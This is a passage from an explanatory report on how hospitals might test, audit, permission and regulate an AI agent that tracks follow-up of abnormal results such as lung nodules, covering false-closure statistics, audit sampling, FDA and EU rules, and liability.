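The easiest way to begin is to test the agent on planted errors, as in Ghafouri's study. One faulty copy of a completed case might lack the second CT, while others might have the wrong date, another patient's scan or a cancelled scan still labelled "completed". The agent should close the original case and leave each faulty copy open. This method quickly produces hundreds of cases with known answers, but it tests only the faults that somebody thought of.

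The next stage is a silent run like Parkland's, with reviewers comparing the agent's decisions with the charts. For nodules, the run takes more than three months, because the agent can't verify a scan before it is due. The hospital also needs to decide in advance what to do when the agent finds a neglected patient. The Houston researchers phoned clinicians about missed results, and it would be hard to justify doing less. A silent run can't show how staff will behave once they begin to rely on the agent.

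A hospital could begin to test whether the agent can be trusted by using it in one department for one kind of result, with a person confirming every closure. It should compare how many patients complete their follow-up there and in departments that don't yet have the agent. It could also add invented cases to the queue to see whether staff still notice false closures.

After that, clinicians should regularly audit a random sample of closed cases without first seeing the agent's reasons. A language model shouldn't do this alone. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, tested an AI system that answers patients' questions after a consultation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 400 cases, and 16 physicians assessed a subset of 85 without knowing who or what had written each answer. The researchers found that automated judges favoured fluent, comprehensive answers, while physicians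 gave more weight to safety, brevity and practical usefulness. Answering questions is a different task from tracking results, but the disagreement is a good reason to keep clinicians in the audit.

Testing also has to continue after deployment, because a follow-up agent may work on a case for months while the hospital changes its software. Little of the research focuses on this. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems, and classed 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a system stays reliable over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality. Mirto and colleagues argue for testing whole runs because many failures arise between components, for instance when a model that works correctly receives incomplete data from a search tool.

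### How many open loops are enough

Suppose an agent wrongly closes a share p of open loops. The chance that it makes no false closures in n independent open loops is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no false closures on 100 open loops is therefore consistent with a false-closure rate of up to about 3%. The table assumes that 8% of abnormal results are open loops, as in the harm model.

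| Rate to rule out | Open loops needed with no false closures | Abnormal results needed | Open loops needed with one false closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | 750 | 95 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 3,750 | 475 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 37,500 | 4,750 |

A hospital with 10,000 abnormal results a month would see 3,750 of them in about 11 days. A practice with 100 a month would need more than three years, so small practices would have to pool their tests or rely on evidence from elsewhere.

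Reviewing the charts would take longer. At the Spokane review's pace of roughly 19 minutes per order, 3,750 charts would take around 1,200 hours. Looking for a single CT should be quicker than assessing harm, but it would still be a lot of work.

Even a good agent, with a true false-closure rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 open loops without an error. A hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample and decide beforehand how many errors it will accept. If it keeps testing until the agent gets 300 in a row without an error, the result will overstate the agent's reliability.

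The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so testing 30 patients ten times each does not provide 300 open loops. A clean result for 300 mixed cases also proves little about a small group within them. If only 40 involve possible cancer, the upper limit for that group is about 7%. The hospital would need 300 open loops from the cancer group alone to rule out a rate of 1%. If a software update changed how the agent makes decisions, the hospital would have to start the count again.

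A limit of 1% is much stricter than the break-even rates of 11% and 43% in the harm model. Those rates are based only on the total number of misses and don't account for how serious or well hidden each miss is. Ideally, the hospital would set its target after measuring how often its own staff wrongly close cases.

### Why a small audit of closures can mislead

An audit of 300 closed cases is a much weaker test than one on 300 open loops. If the agent in the harm model also correctly marks all 9,200 closed loops as closed, its 40 monthly errors are spread among 9,240 closures. A random sample of 300 closures would contain an average of 1.3 errors, and about 27% of such samples would contain none.

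If auditors checked a sample of 300 closures and found no false ones, they could conclude only that fewer than about 1% of all closures were false. That could still mean 92 false closures a month, more than a tenth of the 800 open loops. To show that the agent wrongly closes fewer than 1% of open loops, they would need to find no false closures in a sample of about 3,450.

Auditing high-risk cases more heavily would therefore make sense. Suppose 1,250 of the monthly results suggest possible cancer and 100 of these are open loops. Checking every closure in this group would mean reading roughly 1,150 charts a month, and after three months the audit would have covered 300 open loops. A smaller random sample could then cover everything else.

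### Flagging, reminding, routing and closing

A hospital should grant an agent each permission separately, because the mistakes differ in how easily someone can correct them.

| Permission | Likely mistake | Position after the mistake | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Overlooks a nodule or raises a false alarm | Usual care continues if staff keep looking | A silent run |
| Reminding | Contacts someone unnecessarily | The case stays open | A silent run, and enough staff to handle the replies |
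| Routing | Sends the result to the wrong person | The case stays open, but the patient loses time and privacy | A test against the correct owner, with recorded acceptance |
| Closing | Removes an open loop from the list | Nobody has a reason to look again | At least 300 open loops without a false closure, repeated for high-risk groups |

If an agent names the correct owner in each of 300 randomly chosen cases, it probably misroutes fewer than 1% of results. The hospital should include cases with absent doctors and recent transfers, because testing only easy cases would reveal little.

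*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar way of matching evidence to what a system may do. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are giving general information, extracting and organising records, making recommendations, and preparing actions for a person to approve. Each level also carries the risks of those below it. Finding the nodule in a report belongs to the second level, and drafting an order for the second CT belongs to the fourth. Closing a case without human approval exceeds the highest level.

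Many hospitals may not have rules for that kind of independence. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) points out that academic medical centres mostly designed their governance for AI that advises a clinician. If an agent sends messages or changes records, a person may supervise it without approving each step. The hospital then has to enforce the agent's limits in software, for example by giving it no access to the command that closes a case, which is stronger protection than instructing it not to use the command.

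### Starting now or waiting

The case for starting soon is that patients are already missing follow-up. In the harm model, 400 of 800 open loops go unresolved each month without an agent. With an agent that only flags cases and sends reminders, and can't close any itself, misses would fall to 160 a month if staff completed follow-up in 80% of cases, or to 360 if they completed 55%. Each year of waiting would therefore mean between 480 and 2,880 additional missed results. Most would do no harm, but a few could be cancers.

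Those figures depend on the agent finding every case of incomplete follow-up and on staff having time to act. Parkland's experience suggests that staff time is the harder condition to meet, since its agent flagged far more patients than the existing team could probably have handled.

One reason to wait is that there is little evidence from real clinical work. No study had shown that any of the 29 agents in Xu and colleagues' map affected it. Ardic concludes that wider adoption will require rigorous clinical validation and transparent governance. A hospital that starts early may also have trouble returning to manual checks, because it could have reassigned the staff who did them.

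Starting with the permissions that leave cases open would partly reconcile these arguments. The main drawback is that staff would still have to confirm closures. At one minute each, 9,200 closures would take about 153 hours a month, close to one full-time job. Someone approving that many cases may also start to click without looking. Fixed rules could safely replace staff confirmation for the simplest cases, such as a repeat potassium test within the normal range, leaving staff more time for nodules and other cases that need judgement.

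### How American rules treat such an agent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued in January, explains which software for health professionals falls outside that definition. It has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and sensors.
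2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can include a radiologist's report.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing or replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent's different functions could therefore have different legal positions. The table is an interpretation based on the FDA's criteria and examples.

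| Function | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Reminding a doctor about an order | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Listing follow-up options from a radiologist's report | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| Measuring the nodule on both CTs | A device, because it analyses images |
| Raising an alarm about possible sepsis | A device, because it detects a life-threatening condition |
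| Recommending care directly to a patient | A device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals |
| Closing a case without review | Unclear |

Two of the FDA's examples show how much the fourth criterion matters. Software that reads a radiologist's report of low bone density and lists follow-up options can fall outside the definition of a device. In another example, software that lists options after a mammogram is a device because the doctor can't see which information it used or what influenced its recommendations.

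The guidance also loosens the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that the earlier interpretation forced developers to invent options where clinical guidelines supported a single best one. The change could help an agent that recommends only a second CT at three months.

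Routing may fall under other exemptions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists separate exclusions for administrative support and for transferring or displaying results. A developer might argue that closing a case is also administrative. A critic could reply that closing a case amounts to deciding that the patient needs no further attention, and that no clinician reviews the basis for that decision. None of the examples in the guidance settles the question. The FDA does warn that automation bias can lead people to fail to act because software did not prompt them, which is the danger of a false closure.

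In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments invited until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and some of its 26 questions are about AI agents (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The law firm Covington (2026) summarises the proposed approach as treating risk as higher when software is more directive or autonomous and when a wrong output would have more serious consequences. Closing a possible cancer case without review would rank high on both counts.

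The paper also considers files that the developer of a general-purpose model could use to give the FDA information about it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. A company that built a follow-up device on another firm's model would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

Hospitals also have voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly, issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which says it has nearly 3,000 member organisations. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, lists governance, data security and the reporting of safety events among the guidance's themes. Reporting would be particularly useful for follow-up agents, since one hospital's report of a false closure could warn others that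 use the same software.

The Joint Commission's certification programme, added in 2026, recognises hospitals and health systems with suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first to earn it, as Hughes (2026) reported in August in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certificate does not cover individual AI products or uses. A certified hospital could still have a follow-up agent with a high false-closure rate.

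### European law and liability

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation sets binding requirements for documenting devices and monitoring them after they go on sale. Mirto and colleagues distinguish these from the Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding guidance on how the regulation interacts with the EU's AI Act. The regulation's requirements apply to an agent only if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A developer that sells an agent for sorting worklists may face lighter duties than one that sells it for deciding whether patients need more care, even if hospitals use both in the same way.

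Neither American nor European device rules fully settle who would compensate a patient after a false closure. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a framework for AI agents in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The framework can guide a hospital's policy but can't settle who is liable in a lawsuit.

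Existing duties mostly fall on people, such as the ordering clinician under the VA's directive or the requesting team under the Royal College of Radiologists' standards. Using an agent would not obviously release them from those duties. A patient might also claim against the hospital for relying on a poorly tested agent, or against the developer for selling a defective one. Claims against developers should be easier in the EU under its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which explicitly treats software as a product.

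A hospital should settle some of this in its contract before the agent handles any cases. The contract could require the developer to announce updates in advance, preserve the evidence behind each closure and report faults found at other hospitals. If an agent wrongly closed the nodule patient's case, the preserved evidence would help establish whether the radiology system had supplied a false status, the agent had matched the wrong scan, or a clinician had approved the closure without checking it.
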